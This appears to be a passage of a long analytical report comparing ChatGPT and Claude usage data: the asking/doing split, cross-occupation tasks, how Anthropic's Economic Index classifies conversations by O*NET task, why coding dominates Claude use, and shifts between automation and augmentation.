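Multimedia's share rose from 2% in July 2024 to 7.8%, but most of that increase had happened by the middle of 2025, when the share had already passed 7% after an earlier image generator caused a spike that April. The share may have dipped and recovered between then and the 7.8% figure, or OpenAI's revisions to earlier months may explain some of the difference.

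The "Multimedia" category is also broader than its name suggests. It includes questions about an image, such as "What does this sign say?", and the classifier's instructions give "Write PPT slides for a tax law conference" and "Create a spreadsheet for mortgage payments" as examples. The 7.8% therefore combines requests for pictures, requests for documents such as slide decks, and some questions about images that don't delegate a task.

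### Has ChatGPT use moved from asking to doing?

The title of OpenAI's August post suggests that people used to ask ChatGPT questions and now give it work to do. OpenAI says so directly in the first line, describing AI as "moving from something people ask to something they put to work".

The post's main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside it. This compares two settings during the same period, so it doesn't show that use is shifting towards "doing" over time.

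The contrast already existed in 2024–25, when, by the estimates above, doing made up 56% of work messages and about 31% of other messages, a ratio of about 1.8. Even if the ratio has since risen above two, people may not be delegating more. For example, if doing had stayed at 56% of work messages and fallen to 27% of other messages, the ratio would have passed two because people were delegating less.

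A real test would track the overall doing share from month to month. Signals provides the necessary data, though not in one place. According to the data dictionary, one downloadable file gives the monthly split between asking, doing and expressing separately for work and non-work messages, and another gives the share of messages that are for work. The overall figure for a month is then

D = w × d₁ + (1 − w) × d₂

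where w is the share of messages that are for work, d₁ is the doing share within work, and d₂ is the doing share outside it. All three matter. Doing could become more common both at work and outside it while the overall share falls, if non-work use grows fast enough.

With 100,000 messages a month, the size of the first Signals sample, a share of around 40% has a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points, so a shift of one or two points would be detectable.

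The August post doesn't report this calculation, or the doing share for any two dates. OpenAI's Signals website shows the split at work for only one month, September 2026. In the 2025 study, the doing share fell by more than eleven points in a year, which is the opposite of the trend in the headline. The share may have recovered since June 2025, and the monthly files contain the numbers needed to check, but the post gives no evidence that it has.

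The headline may also be true of AI use as a whole, even if the data behind it don't show it. Signals leaves out Codex and company accounts, where a lot of delegation probably happens. If people take their larger tasks there and keep ChatGPT for questions, the doing share in Signals will fall while total delegated work rises.

### Tasks from other people's jobs

Chin and Richmond studied for OpenAI how often people seek help with tasks from other occupations. They looked at US workers in customer experience, design, engineering, finance, human resources, legal, marketing and sales. They took each person's role from their ChatGPT Business account and sampled work messages from that person's individual account.

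A model matched each message to one of O\*NET's detailed work activities. The researchers then sorted the activities into three classes. An activity is generic if it resembles work common to most occupation groups. Otherwise, it is within the user's occupation if O\*NET links it to that occupation, or if its description is similar enough to that of a linked activity. Everything else is cross-occupation. For a marketer, writing an email or scheduling a meeting would be generic, drafting an advert would be within her occupation, and fixing a script on the company website would be cross-occupation.

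The headline figure of 43.5% comes from leaving out the generic messages:

| Class of message | Share of all work messages | Share after removing generic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 61.5% | – |
| Within the user's occupation | 21.8% | 56.5% |
| Cross-occupation | 16.8% | 43.5% |

Tasks from another occupation account for 16.8% of work messages. Only 38.6% of work messages are specific to any occupation, and among those the share is 43.5% (16.8 ÷ 38.6). A reader who sees only the second figure could wrongly conclude that people spend nearly half their working time on ChatGPT doing tasks from other occupations.

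The choice of base matters even more for individual occupations. Without the generic messages, the cross-occupation share is 77% for customer experience workers, 75% for designers and 69% for human resources workers. These shares are high partly because people in these jobs send relatively few messages that count as specific to their own work under O*NET.

Some tasks are common in almost every group of workers. Calculating financial data is among the three most common finance tasks in all seven groups outside finance, and troubleshooting computer applications is among the three most common engineering tasks in all seven groups outside engineering. Marketing tasks have the largest share outside their own field, making up an average of 8.9% of other workers' messages, compared with 7.4% for engineering tasks and 1.7% for design tasks.

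However, the way O*NET matches tasks to occupations can be odd. Chin and Richmond count communicating with government agencies as closest to legal work, and it accounts for 21% of the legal-type messages from customer experience workers, although a customer support worker who writes to a licensing office isn't obviously doing legal work. The results also depend on how the researchers assign tasks. They report that between 11% and 30% of messages are cross-occupation across the eight groups, but give 35.2% for designers. The second figure seems to come from a stricter method that assigns each activity to only one occupation, whereas the first allows an activity to belong to several.

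Everyone in the sample has a business account, but the messages come from their individual accounts. People may well keep their core work in the business account and use the individual one for miscellaneous tasks, in which case the study would overstate how often they cross into other fields. On the other hand, Chin and Richmond drop occupation-specific messages that match none of the eight groups, such as those about healthcare. This lowers the figure, because it excludes cases such as a salesperson asking about a medical task.

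OpenAI infers in *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026), its summary of the research, that a substantial part of work-related use comes from people expanding their roles. In the full report, Chin and Richmond are rightly more careful and acknowledge that they can't tell how the same people would have divided their work without AI. Workers did tasks associated with other occupations long before ChatGPT existed, such as salespeople calculating discounts and office staff fixing each other's printers. To show that roles are expanding, the researchers would need to compare the same workers before and after they started using AI, or at least show that the share of cross-occupation use is rising.

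One comparison in the report fits the idea that people turn to ChatGPT when no specialist is available. Among users with a typical number of messages, the cross-occupation share is 18.9% in workspaces with two to five seats and 16.3% in those with more than a hundred. The difference is small, and the heaviest users show no such pattern. Small firms also differ from large ones in many other ways, including how specialised their jobs are.

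Chin and Richmond don't separate asking from doing, so we can tell little about how much work people hand over when they cross into another occupation. A lawyer's question about what a spreadsheet formula means and a lawyer's request for a complete financial model for a merger would each count as one message about finance.

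## What do people use Claude for, and why does the picture differ from ChatGPT?

Computing is by far the largest use of Claude. In Anthropic's Economic Index reports up to March 2026, tasks from computer and mathematical occupations made up between 34% and 40% of conversations on Claude.ai. In OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, computer programming made up 4.2% of messages. The two companies used very different methods, and Anthropic's classifies conversations using a list of American jobs.

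### From a conversation to an occupation

O\*NET has nearly 20,000 task descriptions, too many to fit in a single prompt. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) therefore arranged the tasks in a tree, using Clio's method for arranging clusters. The tree has 12 broad categories at the top, 474 narrower ones in the middle and 19,530 O\*NET tasks at the bottom.

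Suppose the order form on the bakery's website stops accepting Saturday orders. The baker pastes the code into Claude and asks for a fix. Her conversation would go through these steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answers yes or no to the question "Does the conversation possibly involve an occupational task?" Here it should answer yes. A no would remove the conversation from the analysis.
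2. Claude reads the 12 top categories and picks one, presumably the one for information technology.
3. Claude picks one of the narrower categories inside it. On average there are about 40 to choose from, and "Program and debug computer systems and machinery" would fit.
4. Claude picks one of the O\*NET tasks inside that category, again from about 40 on average. The likely choice is modifying existing software to correct errors.
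5. The researchers look up which occupations O\*NET lists for the task. If it lists two, each gets half a conversation.
6. They add up the occupations in each major group. The baker's request ends up in "computer and mathematical".

Claude assigns each conversation only one task. If the baker had also asked for a newsletter, Claude would have had to choose the more pertinent request, and the figures would have omitted the other. Handa and colleagues also tried allowing up to three tasks per conversation and got similar overall results.

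The label describes the task, not the user's job, so the Index counts the baker's conversation as programming. The tenant's translation would probably count as "arts, design, entertainment, sports and media", because the US classification of occupations puts translators there. Handa and colleagues point out that some nutrition questions come from dietitians and others from people planning their own meals.

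The tasks people bring to Claude can differ widely from those that define their jobs. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, managers were 23% of the respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic thinks managers use Claude for tasks such as writing or analysis, which O\*NET lists under other occupations. Managers may also be unusually willing to answer surveys, which would widen the gap.

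Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations by hand and judged the label acceptable for 95.3% of them at the top of the tree, 91.3% in the middle and 86% at the level of individual tasks. "Acceptable" is a lenient standard, since several tasks may fit one conversation.

In a harder test, they grouped 2.8 million conversations into clusters, matched each cluster to a task, and compared the results with those from matching each conversation separately. The correlation between the two methods was at least 0.95 for the major occupation groups, but as low as 0.70 for single occupations and 0.47 for single tasks. Many O\*NET tasks are near-duplicates, so a small change in method can change which task a conversation is matched to. The share for computing as a whole is therefore fairly dependable, much more so than the share for any particular computing task.

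In their Copilot study, *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson and colleagues also object that giving each conversation a single O\*NET task hides abilities that are useful across many jobs, because O\*NET tasks belong to particular occupations. Debugging is easy to classify because most of the occupations that do it are in the same group. But summarising a report could be part of almost any office job, and Claude has to assign the conversation to just one.

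### The first results

The first Index figures for tasks and occupations come from one million conversations in the week before Christmas 2024. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 37.2% of them, although only about 4% of US workers have jobs in that category. The next largest categories were arts and media (10.3%), education (9.3%), and office and administrative work (7.9%), according to Anthropic's summary of the release. Physical work such as farming and transport barely appeared.

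Handa and colleagues also looked at how many of each occupation's tasks showed any use of Claude:

| Share of an occupation's tasks with some use | Occupations that reach it |
|---|---|
| At least 10% | About 57% |
| At least 25% | About 36% |
| At least 50% | About 11% |
| At least 75% | About 4% |

People used Claude for 25% of physical therapists' tasks, for example, including research and patient education but not hands-on treatment.

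It's easy to read too much into the 36% figure. A task counted as "used" if it appeared in at least 15 conversations (0.0015% of the sample) from at least five accounts, so more tasks would meet that threshold in a larger sample even if people's habits stayed the same. The users also don't have to work in the occupation. Some of the conversations counted under physical therapists may have come from patients with sore knees.

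According to Anthropic's later reports, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations. That figure counts every task seen in any sample so far, so it can't fall. It barely moved between November 2025 and February 2026, and Anthropic found that almost all the tasks in the February sample had already appeared in an earlier one.

### What changed by February 2026

The figures below come from the September 2025 report by Appel and colleagues and from Anthropic's reports of January and March 2026. Anthropic labels the first release "January 2025", although its task data are from December.

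| | Jan 2025 | Mar 2025 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical tasks, Claude.ai | 37.2% | 39.6% | 36.9% | 34% | 35% |
| Education and library tasks, Claude.ai | 9.3% | 11.0% | 12.7% | 15% | – |
| Ten commonest tasks, Claude.ai | 21% | – | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| Computer and mathematical tasks, API | – | – | 44% | 46% | – |
| Ten commonest tasks, API | – | – | 28% | 32% | 33% |

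Computing has stayed at a little over a third of Claude.ai conversations since its peak of about 40% in March 2025. Changes of a point or two probably mean nothing, since Anthropic's January 2026 report gives the November share as 34% in one chapter and 36% in another. It also gives the API share as 46% and then 52%. In March, Anthropic wrote that computing's share of Claude.ai had decreased by 18% since August. If that is a relative fall, the share would be near 30%, not the 35% given in the same report.

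Within computing, use shifted toward writing new code and away from debugging. Appel and colleagues found that between the first release and August 2025, writing new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations, while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. They suggest that models had become reliable enough for people to spend less time fixing problems. These figures are sums of individual O\*NET tasks, the least dependable level of the data, but noise is unlikely to explain a doubling.

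The education category consists mostly of help with coursework and preparing teaching materials. A student's request for an explanation of photosynthesis therefore counts as a teacher's task. The category's share rose from 9% to 15%, partly because the first sample came from the week before Christmas and the last from mid-November, when most students are busy. But the share was already 12.7% in August, when schools across the northern hemisphere were closed, so term dates can't explain the whole rise.

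The share of conversations that go to the ten most common tasks rose gradually to 24% by November 2025, then fell to 19%. Anthropic's two explanations for the fall are that coding was moving from Claude.ai to the API, mainly through Claude Code, and that the mix of users and purposes changed. Coursework dropped from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up.

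The second explanation fits the published figures better. If much of the coding had left Claude.ai, computing's share should have fallen, but it rose from 34% to 35%. Work use was 46% in both November and February, with the February figure calculated by subtraction. Coding may still have left Claude.ai if other computing questions replaced it. The new conversations included more questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance, which are spread over many O\*NET tasks.

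API traffic looks more like office work than Claude.ai conversations do. Modifying software to correct errors is the most common task in both, but it accounts for about 10% of API records and 6% of conversations. Office and administrative tasks reached 13% of API traffic in November, as businesses set up programs to handle email, process documents and schedule appointments. Education tasks were 4% of API traffic, compared with 16% of Claude.ai conversations. Sales outreach, such as drafting cold emails, and automated trading each at least doubled their share of API traffic in the three months to February.

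These percentages are based on different units. An API record is a single request with its response, and Claude Code splits a programming job into many small requests, which Anthropic labels separately. An afternoon's work on the bakery's website could be one conversation on Claude.ai or a few hundred records in the API data. Some of the API's higher coding share may come from this difference in counting.

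### What the conversations produce

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic also classified conversations by their main output, which it calls an artifact. Its classifier, which covers more than 30 kinds of artifact, found one in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Explanations were the most common (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

An answer typed into the chat window counts as an artifact, so the 93% doesn't mean that people delegated work in nearly every conversation. Conversational outputs such as explanations and guidance account for about a third of conversations, written deliverables such as documents and presentations for another third, and code and technical work for about a sixth.

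A sixth is only about half of computing's usual share on Claude.ai. The figures differ partly because they cover different dates and products, and partly because a computing task doesn't always produce code. If the baker asks why her form rejects Saturdays and Claude tells her, the O\*NET label will be a programmer's task, but the artifact will be an explanation.

The outputs depend heavily on the purpose of the conversation:

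| Purpose | Most common outputs |
|---|---|
| Work | Documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%), email drafts (7%), analyses and summaries (6%) |
| Coursework | Documents and reports (21%), explanations (20%), educational materials (11%), academic papers (6%) |
| Personal | Explanations (25%), recommendations (22%) |

People mostly ask Claude to make things for work and to give them information in personal conversations, only 6% of which produce a document. ChatGPT use shows the same split between doing and asking.

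More than 80% of the conversations that produce recipes, guidance or creative writing are personal, while about 80% of those that produce marketing content, blog posts or database queries are for work. Translations divide almost evenly, with 42% for work and 44% personal. Plans also divide almost evenly, but personal plans are typically travel itineraries and workout schedules, while work plans are more often about starting a business or publishing content.

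### Weekdays and weekends

Anthropic's daily samples also show that personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Business correspondence, marketing copy and slide decks make up a smaller share at weekends, while emotional support, medical questions and investment advice make up a larger one. The shift is largest in high-income countries.

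The personal share could rise at the weekend just because people use Claude less for work and coursework. Out of every 100 weekday conversations, about 35 are personal and 65 are for work or coursework. If work and coursework conversations fell to 36 at the weekend and personal ones stayed at 35, the personal share would rise to 49%. Anthropic reports only the shares, so we can't tell whether people also have more personal conversations at the weekend.

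The kinds of request do change on weekends, though. Conversations about starting a business are most common then, and those about job applications become less common. In Claude Code, people work less on data storage and the server side of software, and more on games, trading programs and AI agents.

Requests also vary by time of day. People ask for the news at about 7 a.m. and for sleep advice at around 5 a.m. Recipe requests are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. Work requests on nights and weekends are more likely to involve the tasks of better-paid occupations. Anthropic suggests that marketing managers and programmers are more likely to work outside normal hours than telemarketers and clerks, though it infers this from the tasks alone.

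### Why is coding so much more common on Claude?

Computing accounted for 37.2% of Claude use in the first Index release, almost nine times programming's 4.2% share in the ChatGPT study. The two studies define coding differently and count different things, and the assistants they cover differ in their users and capabilities.

Differences in labels explain a good part of the gap. "Computer and mathematical" includes network maintenance, data science and fixing a printer driver, whereas OpenAI's 4.2% is for programming alone. How much this matters is clear from Handa and colleagues' own paper, where the share depends on which categories one adds up:

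| Measure of computing on Claude | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Top-level category for IT and related work | Nearly 50% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | 37.2% |
| Software and website development, plus programming and debugging | About 25% |

Appel and colleagues added up the tasks for writing and debugging code and got about 22% of Claude use in August 2025. The June 2026 artifact labels put code and technical work at about a sixth, but they leave out people who only wanted a bug explained. Even this lowest figure is four times the ChatGPT share. Using OpenAI's broader category of technical help doesn't close the gap either, because that category fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later.

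Handa and colleagues also excluded conversations with no occupational task, which would inflate Claude's figure, while ChatGPT's 4.2% is a share of all messages. But to explain the whole gap, the screen would have had to remove almost nine in ten conversations. That seems very unlikely, because a conversation passed if it "possibly" involved an occupational task. The pattern across occupation groups was also much the same in the 2.8 million conversations that they grouped into clusters without screening them first.

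Counting conversations instead of messages probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Let *s* be the share of conversations about computing, and *r* the average number of messages in a computing conversation divided by the average in other conversations. Computing's share of messages is then

m = sr / (sr + 1 − s)

With *s* at 0.37, *m* falls to 0.042 only if *r* is about 0.075, so computing conversations would have to be about one-thirteenth as long as the rest. They are more likely to be longer than average, because Handa and colleagues found that the conversations in which people repeatedly report back what happened, such as a new error message, were overwhelmingly about coding. If computing conversations were 1.5 times as long as the others, they would make up about 47% of Claude's messages.

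Occupational shares on Claude were almost the same when accounts were counted instead of conversations, so the large share of coding isn't due to a few programmers with hundreds of short conversations. Coding's share would presumably be even larger if measured by volume of text. Among work conversations in the June 2026 data, those that build apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median.

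Claude's larger share of work use explains little of the gap in programming, even though programming is often work. Work made up roughly 36% of the messages in the ChatGPT sample, by the estimate given earlier, and programming made up 4.2%. Even if every programming message had been for work, programming would have been only about 12% of work messages (4.2 ÷ 36). Raising ChatGPT's work share to Claude's 46%, while keeping the mix of tasks within work and non-work messages the same, would lift programming to at most 5.4% of all messages.

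The remaining explanations are the users and the products, and both clearly matter. In India, coding tasks were over half of all Claude use in August 2025, compared with roughly a third worldwide. Both figures use the same product, labels and unit, so the difference must come from who uses Claude in India and what they want it for. More generally, Appel and colleagues find that coding makes up a larger share of use in countries where few people use Claude, and that the mix broadens as more people take it up. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users by the middle of 2025, so programmers were probably a small minority of them.

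Usage differs between products even within one company. EconoTimes reports that in Anthropic's study of researchers, data analysis made up 33.7% of Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions. New features can also create uses. After Anthropic gave Claude web search in March 2025, the share of conversations about searching electronic sources rose from 0.03% to 0.49%. ChatGPT can also generate images, which Claude.ai couldn't do at the time of the first Index paper, but images can't account for much of the gap in programming. Multimedia was just over 7% of ChatGPT messages in mid-2025, and leaving it out would raise programming's share only from 4.2% to about 4.5%.

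The published data can't separate the effect of the users from that of the product, because people choose an assistant for the work they have in mind. When Handa and colleagues compared two Claude models, they found more coding on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and more creative writing on Claude 3 Opus. Sonnet was better at code, and many users knew it. If a programmer switches from ChatGPT because she hears that Claude is good at code, coding's share of use rises on Claude and falls on ChatGPT, and it would be arbitrary to credit either her or the model for the change. Records from people who use both assistants would help, because researchers could compare how the same person uses each one.

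The effect of the labels would be easier to isolate. Handa and colleagues have published their prompts, so anyone could run the Index's method on the WildChat conversations that OpenAI has labelled and compare how many count as "computer and mathematical" under the Index's scheme with how many count as "computer programming" under OpenAI's.

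## How often do people hand a task over instead of working through it with the assistant?

In the samples with available figures, people handed the task over in 41% to 49% of Claude.ai conversations. The share is much higher for requests that businesses' software sends to Claude. These figures come from a label that records how the user and Claude divided the work, regardless of subject.

### The five patterns

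Anthropic sorts conversations into five interaction patterns. Two count as automation, where the aim is to get a task completed, and three as augmentation, where the user and Claude collaborate. The examples here are invented.

| Pattern | Group | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Gives Claude a task, with minimal back-and-forth | The tenant pastes in her landlord's letter, asks for a translation and leaves with it. |
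| Feedback loop | Automation | Has Claude do the task and gives feedback as needed | The baker asks Claude to fix her order form. She tries the new code, pastes in the error message, and repeats this until the form works. |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works on the task together with Claude | The baker and Claude write the "About us" page. She supplies the family history, rewrites the opening and asks for ideas for the ending. |
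| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | The patient asks what "idiopathic" means, then how doctors treat such conditions. |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for feedback on her own work | The tenant drafts a reply to her landlord and asks whether it sounds rude. |

An automated task can still be a narrow one. Augmentation includes conversations in which the person isn't working through a task with Claude, such as when a patient only wants to know something.

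Some exchanges fit two patterns. Suppose the baker asks Claude for an email telling her flour supplier that she is switching to another mill. She then asks for a less formal version, tells Claude to add that she may come back in spring, and sends the third draft.

The baker's exchange with Claude could be a feedback loop, because Claude wrote every word and the baker only reacted. In June 2026, Anthropic illustrated feedback loops with almost the same case, a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. But the exchange could also be task iteration, because the email took shape over three rounds and the baker added something Claude couldn't have known.

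The short definitions don't state how much a user has to contribute before an exchange counts as collaborative, which determines whether the whole conversation is classed as automation or augmentation. The user's phrasing may matter too. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives "let's write this report together" as its example of augmentation. If the baker had opened with those words, a classifier might well have chosen task iteration, even if she had contributed no more than she did.

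### The figures for Claude.ai

| Sample | Augmentation | Automation | Directive | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% | 14% |
| August 2025 | About 47% | About 49% | 39% | About 10% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% | 13% |
| February 2026 | 53% | 44% | About 32% | About 12% |

The feedback loop column is automation minus directive. The August split comes from the January 2026 report, in which Anthropic wrote that augmentation had since risen five percentage points to 52% and automation had fallen four to 45%. The March 2025 figures are missing, but augmentation must still have exceeded automation then, because Appel and colleagues describe their September 2025 report as the first in which automation was higher.

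The February figures are less well sourced, because Anthropic says only that augmentation on Claude.ai rose slightly because of small increases in validation and learning. The 53% appears in PPC Land's *experienced claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*, and the 44% in an unofficial summary, Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). The June 2026 report uses the two categories, but its main text doesn't update the overall split.

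For the first sample, Anthropic originally reported 57% augmentation and 43% automation, but its later reports give 56% and 41%. The later figures add up to only 97%, probably because some conversations match none of the five patterns, as a footnote in the January 2026 report indicates. Anthropic seems to have left these conversations out before calculating the original shares. For example, exact values of 55.6% and 41.4% would become 57.3% and 42.7% when divided by 97%. Another footnote mentions a change of classifier, but it concerns the newer samples, so it probably isn't the cause.

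Business Data Solutions also gives all five patterns for February 2026, split by how long ago people signed up. The last column is an estimate.

| Pattern | Signed up less than six months ago | Signed up at least six months ago | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% | About 33% |
| Feedback loop | 11.7% | 12.1% | About 12% |
| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% | About 26% |
| Learning | 21.3% | 24.7% | About 23% |
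| Validation | 4.4% | 5.6% | About 5% |

Each group's figures add up to 100%, so they must also leave out conversations that match no pattern. On that basis, automation is 49.8% for newer users, 41.5% for longer-standing users and 45.4% overall (44 ÷ 97). The longer-standing users' share of conversations is therefore about

(49.8 − 45.4) / (49.8 − 41.5) ≈ 53%

and weighting the two groups accordingly gives the last column. Multiplying the directive and feedback loop estimates by 97% gives the February figures in the earlier table.

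Augmentation leads only if learning counts as collaboration. Excluding learning conversations leaves about 77% of the total, and automation makes up 59% of that (45.4 ÷ 76.9). So when people bring Claude a task or a piece of their own work, they hand it over more often than they work through it together. This is a rough estimate from a secondary source, but it is a better measure of how often people hand tasks over than the headline split.

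Learning is also the closest match to OpenAI's "asking" category. Translating a letter and going back and forth over an email would both count as "doing", so a reader who equates augmentation with asking, or automation with doing, would misread both companies' figures.

The classification of borderline cases could change the headline finding. If the classifier had put one in five of the task iteration conversations under feedback loops instead, automation would have been the majority, at about 51% of the classified conversations.

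### Why automation rose and then fell

Sampling error can't explain the changes. With a million conversations, the standard error of a share near 50% is about 0.05 percentage points.

The choice of classifier matters far more. Appel and colleagues labelled the August conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic had used Sonnet 3.7 for the previous sample. When they relabelled the August data with Sonnet 3.7, the automation share fell from 49% to 45%, but they still found a significant rise in directive conversations.

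For November, Anthropic changed the classifier again, to Sonnet 4.5, and automation was 45%. The fall since August was the same size as the difference between two classifiers' results on the same August conversations. Anthropic says changing the model tends to have modest effects. That seems fair, but the fall was modest too, and the report doesn't include Sonnet 4.5 results for the August data.

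The directive share changed more, rising 12 points and then falling 7. Part of that change was a shift between directive conversations and feedback loops, which fell from 14% to 10% and then rose to 13%. A tenant's conversation about a translation counts as directive if they accept the first version, but might count as a feedback loop if they ask for a more literal one. Claude does the translating either way, so the directive share alone exaggerates how much delegation changed.

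Changes in the kinds of work people brought to Claude are a weak explanation for these shifts. Appel and colleagues found that directive use rose across a wide range of occupational categories, and Anthropic describes the shift back toward augmentation in November as similarly broad. The school year doesn't seem to explain the November shift either. More students use Claude in November than in August, but that should mainly have raised the share of learning conversations, whereas the increase in augmentation came mainly from task iteration.

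A change in the user base, which Appel and colleagues also suggested, is unlikely on its own to explain either the earlier 12-point rise in the directive share or the later 7-point fall. Newer users do hand tasks over more, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* puts the gap in directive use between newer and longer-standing users at 8.7 percentage points. For a change in the mix of users to lower the directive share by 7 points, longer-standing users' share of conversations would have had to rise by about 80 percentage points in three months (7 ÷ 8.7). The 12-point rise is larger than the whole gap, so even replacing every longer-standing user with a new one wouldn't have produced it. The gap may have been wider in 2025, but it would have had to be much wider to account for either change.

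The February sample supports the same conclusion. It overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which Anthropic notes brought in many first-time users. These users should have increased automation, but automation fell slightly.

Users also differ by country. To separate this from task mix, Appel and colleagues calculated the automation share that each country would have if its users automated every task at the worldwide rate:

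E = Σₜ sₜ aₜ

Here sₜ is task *t*'s share of the country's conversations, and aₜ is the share of conversations on that task that are automated worldwide. They then looked at the differences that task mix couldn't account for. Countries that used Claude more per person automated less, by about 3 percentage points for each extra point on Anthropic's usage index. (A country scores 1 if its share of Claude use equals its share of the working-age population.)

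Growth in countries with little use per person would therefore raise automation. This may have contributed to the rise up to August, but there are no earlier country figures to check this against. It can't easily explain the fall, because Anthropic found that use was about as concentrated across countries in November as in August.

Appel and colleagues found that a notable fraction of use in Utah was possibly linked to coordinated abuse, and that directive use there was much higher than average. But only about 8,300 of the million conversations came from Utah. Even if all of them had been directive, they would have raised the worldwide share of directive use by only about half a percentage point.

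Better models could be one reason the directive share rose. If Claude's first answer is good enough more often, people need fewer follow-ups, and more conversations count as directive instead of task iteration. Something else must also affect the share, because it fell between August and November even though models didn't get worse.

Appel and colleagues also proposed that people were learning to trust Claude with whole tasks. If so, experienced users should delegate more than beginners. By March 2026 Anthropic had found that they delegated less, and acknowledged that this counted against its earlier hypothesis. The evidence isn't conclusive, because early adopters may always have worked differently and people who gave up on Claude aren't in the sample. Longer-standing users' conversations also succeeded more often, by about 3 percentage points among people doing the same narrow task. That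 doesn't show that iterating is the reason, and Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded.

Anthropic suggests that the November drop may be due to product changes that encouraged people to stay involved. Claude had gained the ability to create files, a memory that persists between conversations, and Skills, a feature for customising workflows. The timing fits, but these changes could just as easily have the opposite effect. Users have less reason to go back and forth with Claude if it can produce a finished spreadsheet and already remembers how they like it. Anthropic could test its explanation by comparing people who used the new features with similar people who didn't.

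There is better evidence that, in general, the product affects how often people hand tasks over. In the June 2026 data, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Anthropic says the requests were similar. People who choose Claude Code for a blog post may already prefer to hand tasks over, but the gap is probably too large for that preference to explain all of it.

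People probably use between two-fifths and half of Claude.ai conversations for automation, and any trend is probably small. Anthropic concluded in January 2026 that the underlying trend was still toward automation, because November's 45% was above the 41% of the first sample. This is weak evidence. The difference is again four points, about what a new classifier can produce, and February's figure was slightly lower.

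### Requests from software

Automation is much more common in API traffic than on Claude.ai. According to Appel and colleagues, 77% of API transcripts in August 2025 showed automation, 12% showed augmentation, and the other 11% fit neither category. In November, about three-quarters were still automated. Directive use alone accounted for 64%, twice its share on Claude.ai.

Much of this difference is real. For example, a shop's program that sorts customer emails has no back-and-forth with Claude about each one. Anthropic expects jobs to change sooner where work moves to the API, and cites customer service as a case.

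But the way Anthropic counts API traffic also makes automation look more common. Each API record contains one request and one response, with almost no room for back-and-forth, so it tends to look directive. If the baker used an app built on Claude to write her email to the flour supplier, her three rounds would become three records. The classifier might label each one directive, though the same exchange on Claude.ai could count as collaboration. Anthropic acknowledges that this way of counting explains part of the difference between the platforms.

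Appel and colleagues also report that automation was more common than augmentation for 97% of the tasks in the API data, compared with 47% on Claude.ai. These figures probably overstate the contrast, because the researchers counted a pattern's share as zero when privacy rules hid it. Augmentation is rare in API traffic, so the rules would hide its share more often than automation's.

Anthropic writes that automation in API use "decreased sharply" in February 2026. Its main text doesn't explain the fall and leaves the details to an appendix. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

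That is plausible because Anthropic also reports that augmentation in API traffic increased only slightly. If automation fell sharply while augmentation rose slightly, the share of records that matched none of the five patterns must have grown. So businesses didn't switch from handing tasks over to collaborating on them.

The most likely cause is Claude Code, which by then supplied a large share of the sampled API traffic. If the baker tells Claude Code to add Saturday deliveries to her order form, she types one instruction, but the program may send dozens of requests. One request might contain the text of a file, and the response might be a command to open another file. Nobody in that exchange is giving Claude a task, learning anything or asking for feedback, so a classifier could reasonably find no pattern.

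The available evidence suggests that people hand over a lot of work in Claude Code. If they handed over less there than in other API products, Claude Code's growth would explain the fall without any counting problem. MediaPost's *Anthropic* reported that in April 2025 Anthropic compared 500,000 coding interactions on Claude.ai and Claude Code and found more automation in Claude Code. The product has changed a lot since then, but the blog posts that took a single prompt suggest that the difference persists. A session can be almost entirely automated even if most of its individual requests don't clearly show it.

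The API series therefore can't show whether businesses delegated less in February 2026 than in November. For that, Anthropic would have to label whole sessions, or publish the figures with and without Claude Code.

### What the labels imply for workers

The split between automation and augmentation doesn't measure whether AI is replacing people or helping them. Collaborative use can still lead to someone losing a job, and handing over tasks can make a worker more valuable. The roughly even split of January 2026 therefore can't support the claim, which Axios reported alongside it, that AI is changing how people work, not whether they do.

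Take an agency with four copywriters who write leaflets. Each starts working through drafts with Claude, and all their conversations count as task iteration. If each copywriter becomes *a* times as productive, and clients order *b* times as many leaflets, the agency needs

4 × b / a

copywriters. If the copywriters work twice as fast and orders rise by half, it needs three, and someone loses a job through what Anthropic would call augmentation. If orders grow two and a half times, it needs five. The conversations could look exactly the same in both cases, because they contain no information about how many leaflets clients will buy.

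Conversely, a directive conversation doesn't necessarily replace a worker. A nurse has Claude turn her notes into a discharge letter, checks it, and spends the time she saved with patients. The tenant who has her letter translated probably wasn't going to hire a translator, so there may have been no paid work to displace.

Appel and colleagues write that both automated and augmented use enhance what people can do, but they expect automation built into companies' systems to bring larger changes in the labour market, possibly including displacement. They also think some workers could gain from it, because complex tasks require a lot of context, and much of that is knowledge only experienced staff have.

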